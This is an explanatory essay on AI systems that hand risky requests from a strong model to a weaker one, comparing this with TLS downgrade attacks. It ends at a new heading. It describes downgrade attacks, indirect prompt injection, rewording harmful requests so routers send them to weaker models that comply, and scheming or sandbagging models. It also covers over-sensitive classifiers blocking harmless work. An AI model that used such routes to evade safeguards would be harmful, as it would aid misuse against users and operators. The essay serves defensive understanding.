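# When deferring to a weaker AI model makes a system safer and when it makes it less safe

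## Why one AI system contains several models

A chatbot or coding assistant often contains several language models, the systems that write the answers, although it usually looks like a single program. These models differ in ability, price and speed. The strong model is the more capable one and answers by default, but a weaker model can answer instead. Handing a request, or the rest of a half-finished task, from the strong model to the weaker one is called a deferral. The capability gap is the difference in their ability at a given task.

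AI companies defer to a weaker model as a safeguard, reasoning that it will give less help to someone who wants to do damage. Security researchers treat deferral as an attack when an outsider forces it, because the weaker model may also be easier to manipulate into causing harm. Either view can be right, depending on the product. Most of these products added their second model for reasons other than safety.

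### Price and speed

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and they charge far more for their best models. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, give an illustrative price list on which the top model costs $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, 25 times the smallest model's prices of $0.20 and $1.20. They compare sending everything to the top model to hiring a senior architect and having them rename files too.

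How much a company saves depends mainly on two numbers. If the strong model costs ρ times as much per request as the weaker one, and a share φ of requests still goes to the strong model, the bill shrinks by a factor of

R = ρ / (φρ + 1 − φ).

With ρ at 25, sending 5% of requests to the strong model cuts the bill about elevenfold, and sending 2% cuts it about seventeenfold. But hard requests tend to be longer, which can remove most of the saving. If that 2% uses a hundred times as many tokens per request as the rest, the bill falls only by a factor of about 1.5. Either way, a system built to save money sends nearly all requests to the weaker model and reserves the strong one for those that show some sign of needing it.

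Agents add to the pressure to use several models. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Microsoft's *Model router in Foundry Models*, a November 2026 product announcement, notes that one agent task can involve dozens of model calls, many of them for routine steps such as summarising a tool's output.

Speed is the other commercial reason, because models that reason at length do better on hard problems but take longer to answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a component that chose between them in real time. Smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit. Many customers had assumed that GPT-5 was one model, and Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that many of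 them resented the loss of control. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports that OpenAI later stopped choosing models automatically for free users and those on its $5 plan, and gave them the fastest and cheapest model by default.

Switching for safety continued after that retreat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the quick setting on two of ChatGPT's paid plans does not automatically move a complex request to longer thinking, but ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety."

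### Routers, triggers and the switch

A component called the router decides which model answers a request. Microsoft's router chooses among more than 40 models. It first drops every model that cannot serve the request, for instance because the request includes an image, and then estimates how well each remaining model would answer. The customer chooses whether the router selects a model based on quality, cost or a balance of the two.

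Some systems skip the prediction and use a cascade, in which the cheapest model answers first, a checker inspects the answer, and the request goes to a stronger model only if the checker rejects it. The checker can improve quality as well as save money. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine two models that are each right half the time, independently of one another. If a perfect checker sent the second model only the requests the first got wrong, the pair would be right 75% of the time. Real checkers are imperfect. For example, checking that an invoice total is a number doesn't confirm that the total is correct.

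It is hard to judge a request's difficulty from its text. "Is this contract valid?" is four words long and may require a lawyer, while extracting every email address from a long document is easy. LiteLLM, which makes routing software, gives the example of a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that reads only the last message may score it as simple, although the work it authorises is substantial. Newer routers, including one Cloudflare released in October 2026, try to estimate stakes as well as difficulty. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that practitioners doubt whether the Cloudflare router's estimates of the stakes stay reliable over a long agent session. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost.

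Safety systems use a different test to decide when to defer. The test that sets off a deferral is called a trigger, and in these systems it is usually a classifier that checks the request for danger, however easy the request is. Anthropic's most capable public models, the Claude Fable series, run such classifiers on every request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted biology task or when the model produces harmful output. When one fires, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with less skill in biology. A deferral set off by a safety check or a failure is called a fallback, as is the model that then answers. OpenAI has also used fallbacks. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains how users of its coding tool can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex after the company has rerouted their requests.

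Triggers make mistakes in both directions. A false positive is a harmless request that the trigger treats as dangerous. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that shortly after launch, even the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests.

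The trigger and the router are parts of the switch, which is the whole mechanism that changes the answering model, including everyone who can influence it. With Fable, Anthropic writes the rules the classifier learns from. The user can turn automatic switching off, or move the conversation back to Fable afterwards. Developers who build on the model through its programming interface get no fallback unless they configure one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so someone who writes a web page can set off a block that the user did nothing to cause.

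### Answering and judging

The Fable system uses less capable models in two different ways. Opus answers users in place of the strong model, while the classifier only evaluates what users ask and what the strong model writes.

A model that judges requests fails differently from one that answers them. A poor judge lets dangerous requests through or stops harmless ones, but the text that reaches the user still comes from another model. When a weaker model answers badly, it does the harm directly, for example by giving bad medical advice or deleting files. A model can also be good at one job and bad at the other, since recognising a request for malware takes much less skill than writing malware. The question of when deferral makes a system safer is mainly about the answering model, but judges matter too because their decisions often trigger the deferral.

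### Four kinds of harm

Whether a change of model helps depends on what could go wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, divides the dangers of AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to which party, if any, intends harm. Structural risks are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no change to a single system would have prevented, so a choice between two models has little bearing on them. The other three are relevant to that choice, and attacks by a third party need a separate category.

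Misuse is harm that the user intends and asks the model to help with, such as a cyberattack on a power station. The user is the adversary and wants to use the model's skill.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email. These instructions are meant to redirect the model, perhaps to send private files to a stranger. Switching models may happen too early to help. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) points out that a safety router that receives only the user's request selects a model before the hidden instructions arrive.

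A model can misbehave on its own, without a human bad actor. Shah and colleagues call this misalignment and define it as the AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" very broadly, so a bias left over from training also counts.

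An honest mistake causes harm that nobody intended and the model did not predict. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. The first remedy Shah and colleagues list for such mistakes is a more capable model, and deferring to a weaker model does the opposite. Average accuracy can hide the resulting errors. Elbakoury and colleagues describe a cheap model that answers 99% of all requests correctly but gets every question about one type of medication interaction wrong. A company that sent all its traffic to that model would meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality while giving a wrong answer to every patient who asked about that interaction.

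Real incidents can combine these kinds of risk. For example, a misaligned model might recruit a malicious human. But we still need the distinction, because deferring to a weaker model can reduce the risk of misuse while increasing the risk of mistakes.

### Other responses to a risky request

When its trigger fires, a system can do something other than defer, such as giving no answer. Deferring to the weaker model may cause less harm than letting the strong model answer but more harm than giving no answer, so whether deferral is an improvement depends on which alternative it is compared with.

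The system can refuse a request without falling back to another model. Anthropic does this when someone tries to extract Fable's reasoning. Another model would be of little use there, since the user wants Fable's own reasoning.

For some cybersecurity and biology requests to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI pauses the response while an additional automated check runs, then either continues or withholds it. The user may be able to retry immediately with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model. This is also a deferral to a weaker model, but the user chooses it, and OpenAI states that this control will not switch models silently.

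The system can ask a person what to do. If a Fable user has turned automatic switching off, a blocked request stops the conversation, and the user decides whether to edit the message or send it to a less capable model. This works when the system has blocked an innocent question by mistake, but not when the user is trying to misuse the model. Preventing misuse requires someone independent, such as a reviewer, or a company that has vetted the user beforehand.

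A system can also hand a request to a stronger model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced this for sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress. OpenAI's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), was that the reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, commercial routers frequently send medical, legal, financial and security questions to a stronger model even when the questions look simple.

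### Two views of the same handover

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5.2 to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. The classifier flags the request and sends it to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. People who favour deferral argue that this reduces the danger because Opus 4.8 is less capable than Fable. Opus also has its own safety systems, which may block the request. If the classifier flags a student's homework question by mistake, the student still gets a competent answer rather than a refusal. Because false positives do so little harm, the company can make the classifier very cautious, which lets it release a model it might otherwise have kept back.

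A router can send a dangerous request to a weak model because it scores the request as simple. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found this happening without anyone tampering with the router. They gave plainly harmful requests to five routers. Three sent only 4 to 10% of them to the strong model, and the other two sent 48% and 69%. In the pair of models whose answers they checked, the weaker one, Mistral-7B, complied every time, while the strong one, GPT-4o, blocked every such request. Yet the open-source routers sent almost all simple arithmetic to GPT-4o. Those models and percentages are long out of date, and compliance does not always lead to damage, since a weak model's instructions may be no good. But the fault does not depend on the generation of model, because nothing about scoring difficulty would particularly lead a router to send a short, dangerous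 question to the model with better defences. People who distrust deferral therefore see the weaker model as the most vulnerable part of the whole system. When an outsider deliberately causes the same handover, security researchers call it a downgrade attack.

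## The case for handing risky requests to a weaker model

People who defend deferral usually begin by pointing out that a weaker model without the skill to write a working exploit will not write one, however cleverly an attacker prompts it and however badly its training turned out. Skill is also easier to test than good values or resistance to manipulation, so a company can have good reason to think the weaker model won't cause a particular kind of harm even if it knows fairly little about the model's character.

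### Inability

AI developers set out this reasoning in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) calls it an inability argument. To meet the paper's standard, the model must be too weak to be dangerous even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

To meet that standard, a developer starts with an outcome it wants to rule out, such as terrorists developing a biological weapon, and works out how a model might contribute. Testing the model on the harmful task itself would be dangerous, so the developer writes proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any model capable of the harmful one should also manage. For example, a proxy task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons development correctly. The developer then trains the model on worked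 examples of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails. Without this training, failure would be weaker evidence that the model is incapable, because ordinary prompting may not bring out everything a model can do, and an advanced model might underperform on purpose.

The argument can still fail if attackers find a route to the harm that the testers missed, or if new software built around the model makes it more capable after its release. Clymer and colleagues therefore ask for a margin of safety, which a developer can show by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that also fails those is much less likely to become dangerous after a later improvement.

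The attraction of the approach is that it avoids a question nobody can answer well. Scheming means secretly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The chance that a model causes a catastrophe by scheming is

P(it schemes) × P(it causes a catastrophe, given that it schemes).

Researchers have no good way to measure how likely a model is to scheme, but *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) explains that tests of ability give evidence about how much damage it could do if it did. The expected harm is the likelihood of scheming multiplied by that damage, so it is close to zero if the model could do almost no damage, even if the model is likely to scheme. The same reasoning applies to misuse, with a malicious user in place of a scheming model.

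Developers have relied mainly on inability arguments so far, but these will eventually stop working for their best models. Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous ability as practical and potentially very convincing, but weak on scalability, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) reach the same conclusion. But a company whose newest model is too capable for an inability argument can keep an older model that isn't, and send the riskiest requests there. If the older model is still good at most things, the company has both a safety argument and a useful product.

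A weaker model can count as trusted if there are grounds to believe it will not cause the harm in question. For example, it may be unable to cause the harm, or it may have a good record in testing and use. AI control researchers, who plan for the possibility that a strong model works against its developers, often rely on a trusted model. Clymer and colleagues point out that developers must justify that trust with separate evidence.

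A weaker model's lack of ability only prevents harms that take skill, such as designing a pathogen. It doesn't stop an agent from following instructions on a web page to email a private file to a stranger, because that takes almost no skill.

### A model too weak to cheat

A small experiment is a nearly pure example of inability. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) asked language models for physical designs, such as an electrical filter with a given cutoff frequency. A program with no machine learning checked each design against the relevant equations and issued a certificate if it passed.

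The researchers included 25 impossible goals. In one, the model had to verify that two orbiting bodies, with 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, had a chirp mass (a particular combination of the two masses) of 50 solar masses. The true figure is 28.1. In the weaker version of the set-up, the model gave the masses to the checking program, so it could substitute two others that do produce 50. It would then get what Vyas and Stoev call a forged certificate, which is a certificate for a system nobody had asked about.

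With that checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash forged two certificates in 25 trials and Llama 3.3 70B forged one. Llama 3.1 8B, roughly a tenth the size of the other Llama model, forged none, but it also never finished a trial. All 25 times, it read the program's replies and then wrote prose instead of certifying a design or declaring the goal impossible.

Vyas and Stoev describe this result as a probe of the boundary and do not count it as a third data point on safety. They ran the small model only on the impossible goals and only with the weaker checker. The sample is also too small to distinguish the models' forgery rates. Zero forgeries in 25 trials is compatible with a true rate of about one in nine, higher than the rate either larger model showed. All three models are also far less capable than those of late 2026.

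Even so, the experiment shows the difficulty with relying on general weakness. A model that never completes a task is as safe as a refusal but no more useful. A company wants a fallback model that is weak specifically at dangerous tasks, so that it can still help a student with homework but can't help an attacker build a weapon.

When Vyas and Stoev changed the checker to read the fixed quantities from the goal, neither of the larger models forged anything. Gemini also produced valid designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals when it worked with the checking program, against 26 without it. Where a reliable check exists, a company can therefore keep using the strong model. But companies use fallbacks for requests such as virology questions, and no program can determine from such a question whether the person asking means harm.

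### What people can already get

The fallback models now in use do not meet Clymer and colleagues' standard of being harmless with every restriction removed. Anthropic sends Fable's flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, and it applies ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards for models with potentially dangerous abilities, to both.

The case for these fallbacks therefore also depends on whether the public can already use the weaker model. If so, someone who receives its answer through a fallback gains very little that they couldn't have got by using that model directly. On this view, the added danger is what matters. Anthropic calls this uplift, meaning help towards serious harm that a person could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine.

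Anthropic applied the same test in June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a gap in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the software vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model Anthropic tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of exploiting a vulnerability. Anthropic concluded that the gap had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. It is now drafting a severity scale for such gaps with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On one of its four criteria, a gap scores low if widely available tools, including weaker models, can do what the gap lets users do.

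This argument is good when the same person could use the same weaker model directly, with the same safeguards, as Fable's users can. It is weaker when those conditions don't hold. For example, a company might withdraw an old model from public use but keep it running as a fallback, or the fallback might start from text the strong model has already written, which someone using the weaker model directly would not have.

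If a weaker model is already available, falling back to it adds little danger, but that doesn't show the model is safe. Once a company has released a model, the comparison no longer counts the harm that model does, and the next release is judged against a higher baseline of harm. If Opus 4.8 gives real help to attackers, the availability argument doesn't count that as a reason against using it as the fallback.

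Availability also doesn't help with honest mistakes. A wrong answer from the weaker model is just as bad for the patient who gets it, even if anyone could have obtained the same answer.

### OpenAI's fallbacks

OpenAI put the idea into practice in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which matches safeguards to dangerous abilities, and that classification required additional protections. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. It also used classifiers to detect signs of suspicious activity and routed high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity.

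The stated reason for going beyond refusals is that defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in the user's code, which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to break into one. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions had caused friction for good-faith security work.

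OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect "a very small portion of traffic". It did not publish a percentage or the classifier score that triggers rerouting. The early checks applied to whole accounts, so a flagged developer lost access to the strong model until they verified their identity through an access programme. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

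With GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users choose whether to switch to Luna, a smaller and weaker model. The larger models, Sol and Terra, have an extra automated check that can start because of what the current request or response contains, or because the account has recently sent many biology or cybersecurity requests that look risky. OpenAI may then check everything the account sends to those models for a while, even on unrelated subjects. Luna does not use this check, which suggests OpenAI regards its lower ability as a safeguard in itself, although OpenAI's usage policies and other protections still apply.

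OpenAI defers to a weaker model in some products and suspends access in others, which is harsher. The models it considers most dangerous are among those with suspension. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* classes its most capable security models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, as High and Critical respectively. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, which OpenAI does not give, the developer receives an error message rather than a weaker model's answer, and can lose access to the model for up to seven days. The whole organisation can lose access if it has not given OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users.

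### Anthropic's fallbacks

Anthropic relies on deferral more heavily. In April 2026 it gave its first Mythos-class model only to a limited group of security teams and infrastructure providers. A public version, Fable 5, followed less than three months later (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A vetted group received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted.

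At launch, Fable 5 had one fallback. Anthropic sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation, which means using a model's output to train a competing one. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic has since given each category its own rule, as its help pages on Fable and Opus explain:

| Flagged request | Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
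|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology or toxicology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; Opus 5 answers under its own safeguards |
| Some work on building frontier language models | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback; Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | No answer | No answer | No answer |

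Dual-use here means useful for both good and harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the newest Fable model still hands flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to less capable models.

The fallback models differ because the capability gap differs by subject. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding software vulnerabilities but remains far behind at turning them into attacks. Opus 5 is also better at cybersecurity than Opus 4.8, so Anthropic sends offensive security requests to the older model. In biology, Anthropic expects the greatest danger to come from long research projects that a model carries out by itself. Opus 5 still has important limitations there, and Anthropic considers it safe enough to answer dual-use biology requests. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology, so it now has classifiers similar to Fable's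 and passes those requests to Opus 5.

The inability argument doesn't explain the whole table. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that requests about building frontier language models could help develop competing systems, which its commercial terms restrict. That is at least partly a business reason. Anthropic has also changed how it handles reasoning extraction. It first sent suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, and it now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning.

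Anthropic also has an incentive to make its fallbacks stronger. When it moved biology requests from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the new fallback scored higher on all of Anthropic's life sciences evaluations, including by 10.2 percentage points on an organic chemistry benchmark. The change made the fallback more useful to a chemistry student but reduced the margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend. The safety of the biology fallback now depends heavily on whether Anthropic is right that the serious danger lies in long autonomous projects.

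### Why not refuse?

Refusing a risky request looks safer than handing it to a weaker model. If the user is trying to build a weapon, giving them no answer is at least as safe as giving them the weaker model's.

It is difficult for a classifier to infer a person's intentions from a request. Anthropic gives two examples of medical work that could look alarming if someone asked for help with it. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this difficulty by disguising dangerous work as ordinary research, so a classifier that stops only obviously malicious requests will miss the most worrying people.

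Anthropic does refuse in the clearest cases, and has long blocked its models from answering a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. It built Fable's wider biology safeguards because it was no longer certain that blocking the narrow set was enough. Opus's own safeguards can also stop a request that falls back from Fable. As a result, there is a small set of requests that none of the models should answer and a much larger set that only the weaker models answer.

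This weakens the objection considerably. A company that could only refuse would face pressure to keep the range of requests it refuses narrow, because every harmless user whose request fell in that range would get no help. Deferring a wide range of requests to a weaker model should therefore be compared with refusing a narrow range.

### A wider trigger

The trade-off can be written down. Suppose the classifier gives each request a probability p of being dangerous. Let H be the harm if the strong model answers a dangerous request, h the harm if the weaker model answers it, and c the cost to a harmless user of losing the strong model's answer. Deferring is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent exceeds the cost it is likely to impose:

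p(H − h) > (1 − p)c.

For a refusal, h is zero and c is large. For a fallback, h is above zero and c is smaller. Write c_r for the cost of a refusal to a harmless user and c_f for the cost of a fallback. Then a fallback justifies a wider trigger than a refusal does whenever

c_f / c_r < 1 − h / H.

The left side is the fallback's burden on harmless users as a fraction of a refusal's burden, and the right side is the fraction of the harm that the fallback removes. If a fallback burdens harmless users a quarter as much as a refusal and removes 90% of the harm, the company should use it on requests that are about three and a half times less likely to be dangerous than those that would justify a refusal. But if the fallback removes only 20% of the harm, the company should make its trigger narrower than it would for a refusal, so a wide trigger makes sense only if the weaker model is much less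 dangerous.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this extra area a safety margin. For Fable 5 it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. At the end of June it again accepted more false positives, with a new classifier that sends more harmless requests from routine coding and debugging to Opus 4.8. A wide margin also helps because someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material.

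Figures in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* suggest that when safeguards wrongly flag a request, handing it to a weaker model avoids most of the performance loss that a refusal would cause. On the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of the tasks that the safeguards diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, if every task counted equally. Had the system refused those tasks and scored zero on them, the combined rate would have been about 19.3%. This is only a rough guide to the loss from false positives, because the diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others.

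### What it costs biologists and security workers

Fable's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, but most sessions have nothing to do with biology or security. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that on the benchmark FrontierBench, the classifiers triggered 42% of the time with Fable 5 and 5% with Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never triggered its classifiers there. For people who do the sort of technical work in that benchmark, the launch version of Fable interfered far more often than the average across all sessions suggests.

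Complaints followed quickly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was being consistent. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model*, many people thought the restrictions were heavy-handed and found Fable unusable for some tasks. Joseph Perla told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla founded a company that makes routing software, so he has a commercial interest in customers using several companies' models. Still, if users do leave for a product with weaker safeguards, a filter that catches a wide range of requests loses some of its benefit.

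Anthropic itself does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development, and it warns people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. False positives are a serious problem for these professionals. A virologist who chooses Fable for its skill in virology gets answers from Opus 5, which they could have used anyway. The availability argument counts against the fallback here, because if an answer from a public model adds little danger, it also adds little benefit for someone who already had that model.

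Anthropic has responded by narrowing the triggers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company said in June it was being more conservative at first and would improve the safeguards over time. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1. Some of that drop came from a rule change that lets Fable look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still redirects exploit writing, penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and vulnerability scans of compiled programs.

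Anthropic's billing rules suggest that cybersecurity requests are still harder to classify accurately. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic does not charge for it in cybersecurity, but does in biology, frontier language-model development and reasoning extraction, the categories where it measures the fewest false positives.

Better classifiers may also reduce the need for a wide margin. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Opus 5 that reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything suspicious for a further check. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Part of that difference reflects looser rules for a less dangerous model, so how much comes from better detection is unclear.

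A more accurate classifier would still not help a virologist whose legitimate work really is dual-use. Both companies have created programmes that check who these users are and then relax the safeguards. Anthropic's life sciences programme gives approved researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research. When Anthropic announced the model, it had enrolled only the first participants, and only certain organisations in the United States were eligible.

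## The case that the weaker model is the weak point

The case for deferral depends on the assumption that the company decides when the weaker model answers. Security researchers distrust that assumption, partly because of a long history of attacks on web encryption in which an outsider made two computers use obsolete encryption even though both supported a modern kind.

### Why browsers fell back to old encryption

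A browser and a website protect their connection with TLS (Transport Layer Security), a protocol that stops other people on the network from reading or altering what they send. TLS replaced an older protocol, SSL, and has had four versions: 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006, 1.2 in 2008 and 1.3 in 2018. Most browsers and servers support more than one version, so they first negotiate which to use. The browser offers the newest version it supports, and the server replies with the newest version they both support.

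Some old servers broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't recognise, instead of replying with an older one. To keep those sites accessible to users, browser makers made the browser try again with an older version, then a still older one if that failed. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the downgrade dance.

A connection can fail because the server is old, because the network had a glitch, or because an attacker who controls the network blocked it. The browser reacted the same way to all three, so an attacker could block every attempt to use TLS until the browser tried SSL 3.0, which dates from 1996. The encryption in SSL 3.0 had a flaw that no reasonable workaround could fix. Möller and colleagues at Google showed that an attacker could exploit this flaw to recover the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. They named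 the attack POODLE.

The POODLE attack needed both a way to force a browser to fall back to SSL 3.0 and a serious flaw in SSL 3.0 itself. Modern browsers and servers would not normally have chosen that version, but its flaw still endangered their users because both kept it available for compatibility.

### Signals, markers and retirement

Switching off SSL 3.0 in either the browser or the server stops POODLE completely, but in 2014 some older systems still needed it. One of POODLE's discoverers therefore helped to standardise a remedy that left old versions available. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) describes a code that a browser adds when it retries with an older version, to mark the retry as a fallback. If the server supports a newer version, the retry was unnecessary, so the server refuses the connection.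 An old server ignores the code and connects as before.

The drawback of the signal is that it replaces a weak connection with a failed one. Moeller and Langley, who designed it, recommended the signal but did not make it compulsory. They wrote that when a new version has just come out and still causes problems, falling back smoothly may be better than not connecting at all. They advised developers to consider whether the older version still gives acceptable protection, and strongly recommended the signal for any fallback to SSL 3.0, which did not give acceptable protection.

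In TLS 1.3, the warning comes from the server. While setting up a connection, the server sends the browser a 32-byte random number. *RFC 9846* (2026), the current standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires a server that supports TLS 1.3 but is about to use 1.2 to replace the last eight bytes of that number with a fixed marker. If a browser that supports TLS 1.3 finds the marker, it must break off the connection, because both sides could have used the newer version. An attacker can't normally remove the marker unnoticed, because the server signs the random number. The marker gives no protection with static RSA, an old way of exchanging keys that doesn't include this signature.

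The most thorough remedy is to remove the old versions. Moriarty and Farrell (2021), in *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, set out the IETF's ban on using or falling back to either version, and explain that removing fallback options leaves attackers fewer places to attack. The ban also made the 2015 signal obsolete, since the only downgrade still permitted is from TLS 1.3 to 1.2, which the marker already covers. The IETF accepted that some old systems could no longer connect as a result. In July 2026 it went further and ruled that new protocols built on TLS must require the latest version (Salz and Aviram, 2026, *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3*).

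Retirement can be very slow. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2016 about a tenth of web servers still supported SSL 2, a protocol even older than the one POODLE exploited. About a quarter still supported a class of weak encryption that the industry had deprecated in 2000.

### Downgrade resilience

Bhargavan and colleagues also gave a formal definition of what these remedies try to achieve. They call the full set of choices for a connection, including its version and algorithms, a mode. Each side starts with a configuration, which lists the modes it supports and prefers. If the two configurations are a and b, a function called Nego gives the mode the two sides would choose if nobody interfered:

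m* = Nego(a, b).

An attacker has downgraded a connection if the two sides complete it in any mode other than m*, the mode they would have chosen without the attack. A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker who can read, change and block messages has almost no chance of doing this.

The paper illustrates the problem with a protocol in which one computer sends a list of options, some strong and some weak, and the other picks one and signs its choice. An attacker between them deletes the strong options from the list, so the second computer picks a weak one. Its signature is still genuine because it covers the choice but not the list. Signing the list as well prevents the attack.

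Bhargavan and colleagues proved that when a protocol is downgrade secure, a flaw in one mode does not affect the security of two sides that would never choose that mode by themselves. Without this property, a flaw in any mode that both sides support can affect their security, however rarely they use it. The researchers proved that SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, is downgrade secure under certain conditions, because both sides sign every message that determines the mode. TLS up to version 1.2 is not downgrade secure in general. The marker in TLS 1.3 came out of this research, which the team did partly with the standard's designers.

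The guarantee doesn't hold if both sides enable a mode that is entirely insecure. No cryptographic method can then stop an attacker from moving them to it, because the check for tampering itself needs some working cryptography. In older versions of TLS, the two sides ended the negotiation by using their new shared key to confirm that they had seen the same messages. An attacker who had already pushed them into a sufficiently weak mode could work out the key and forge the confirmation.

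An AI system could have the same flaw if a weaker model both answers first and decides whether to call the strong model for help. An attacker who deceives the weaker model has also deceived the component that was meant to detect the attack. The decision to call for help is more trustworthy if something other than the weaker model makes it.

### How far the comparison holds

For an AI system, downgrade resilience would mean that an attacker can't change which model answers. This is easy to define when an outsider has planted instructions in a web page, because the company can run the same request with and without the planted text and check whether the same model answers both times.

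Tampering is harder to define for misuse, because the user writes the whole request. Someone who rewords a dangerous question to look simple hasn't altered anybody else's message, and there is no original version to compare it with. The company would have to choose the model based on what the user is really asking for, and routers are often bad at judging that.

AI models also can't be ranked as simply as TLS versions. Moriarty and Farrell could write that every other version of TLS is more secure than 1.0, but a weaker model may be both easier to manipulate and less able to do damage once manipulated. The comparison with TLS is therefore closest when the weaker model is easier to manipulate but can still do the harm in question, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

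Some systems call a weaker model whenever the strong one fails to respond. These systems have the same problem as the old browsers in the TLS story, because they react the same way whether a failure is accidental or deliberate.

### The worst model an attacker can reach

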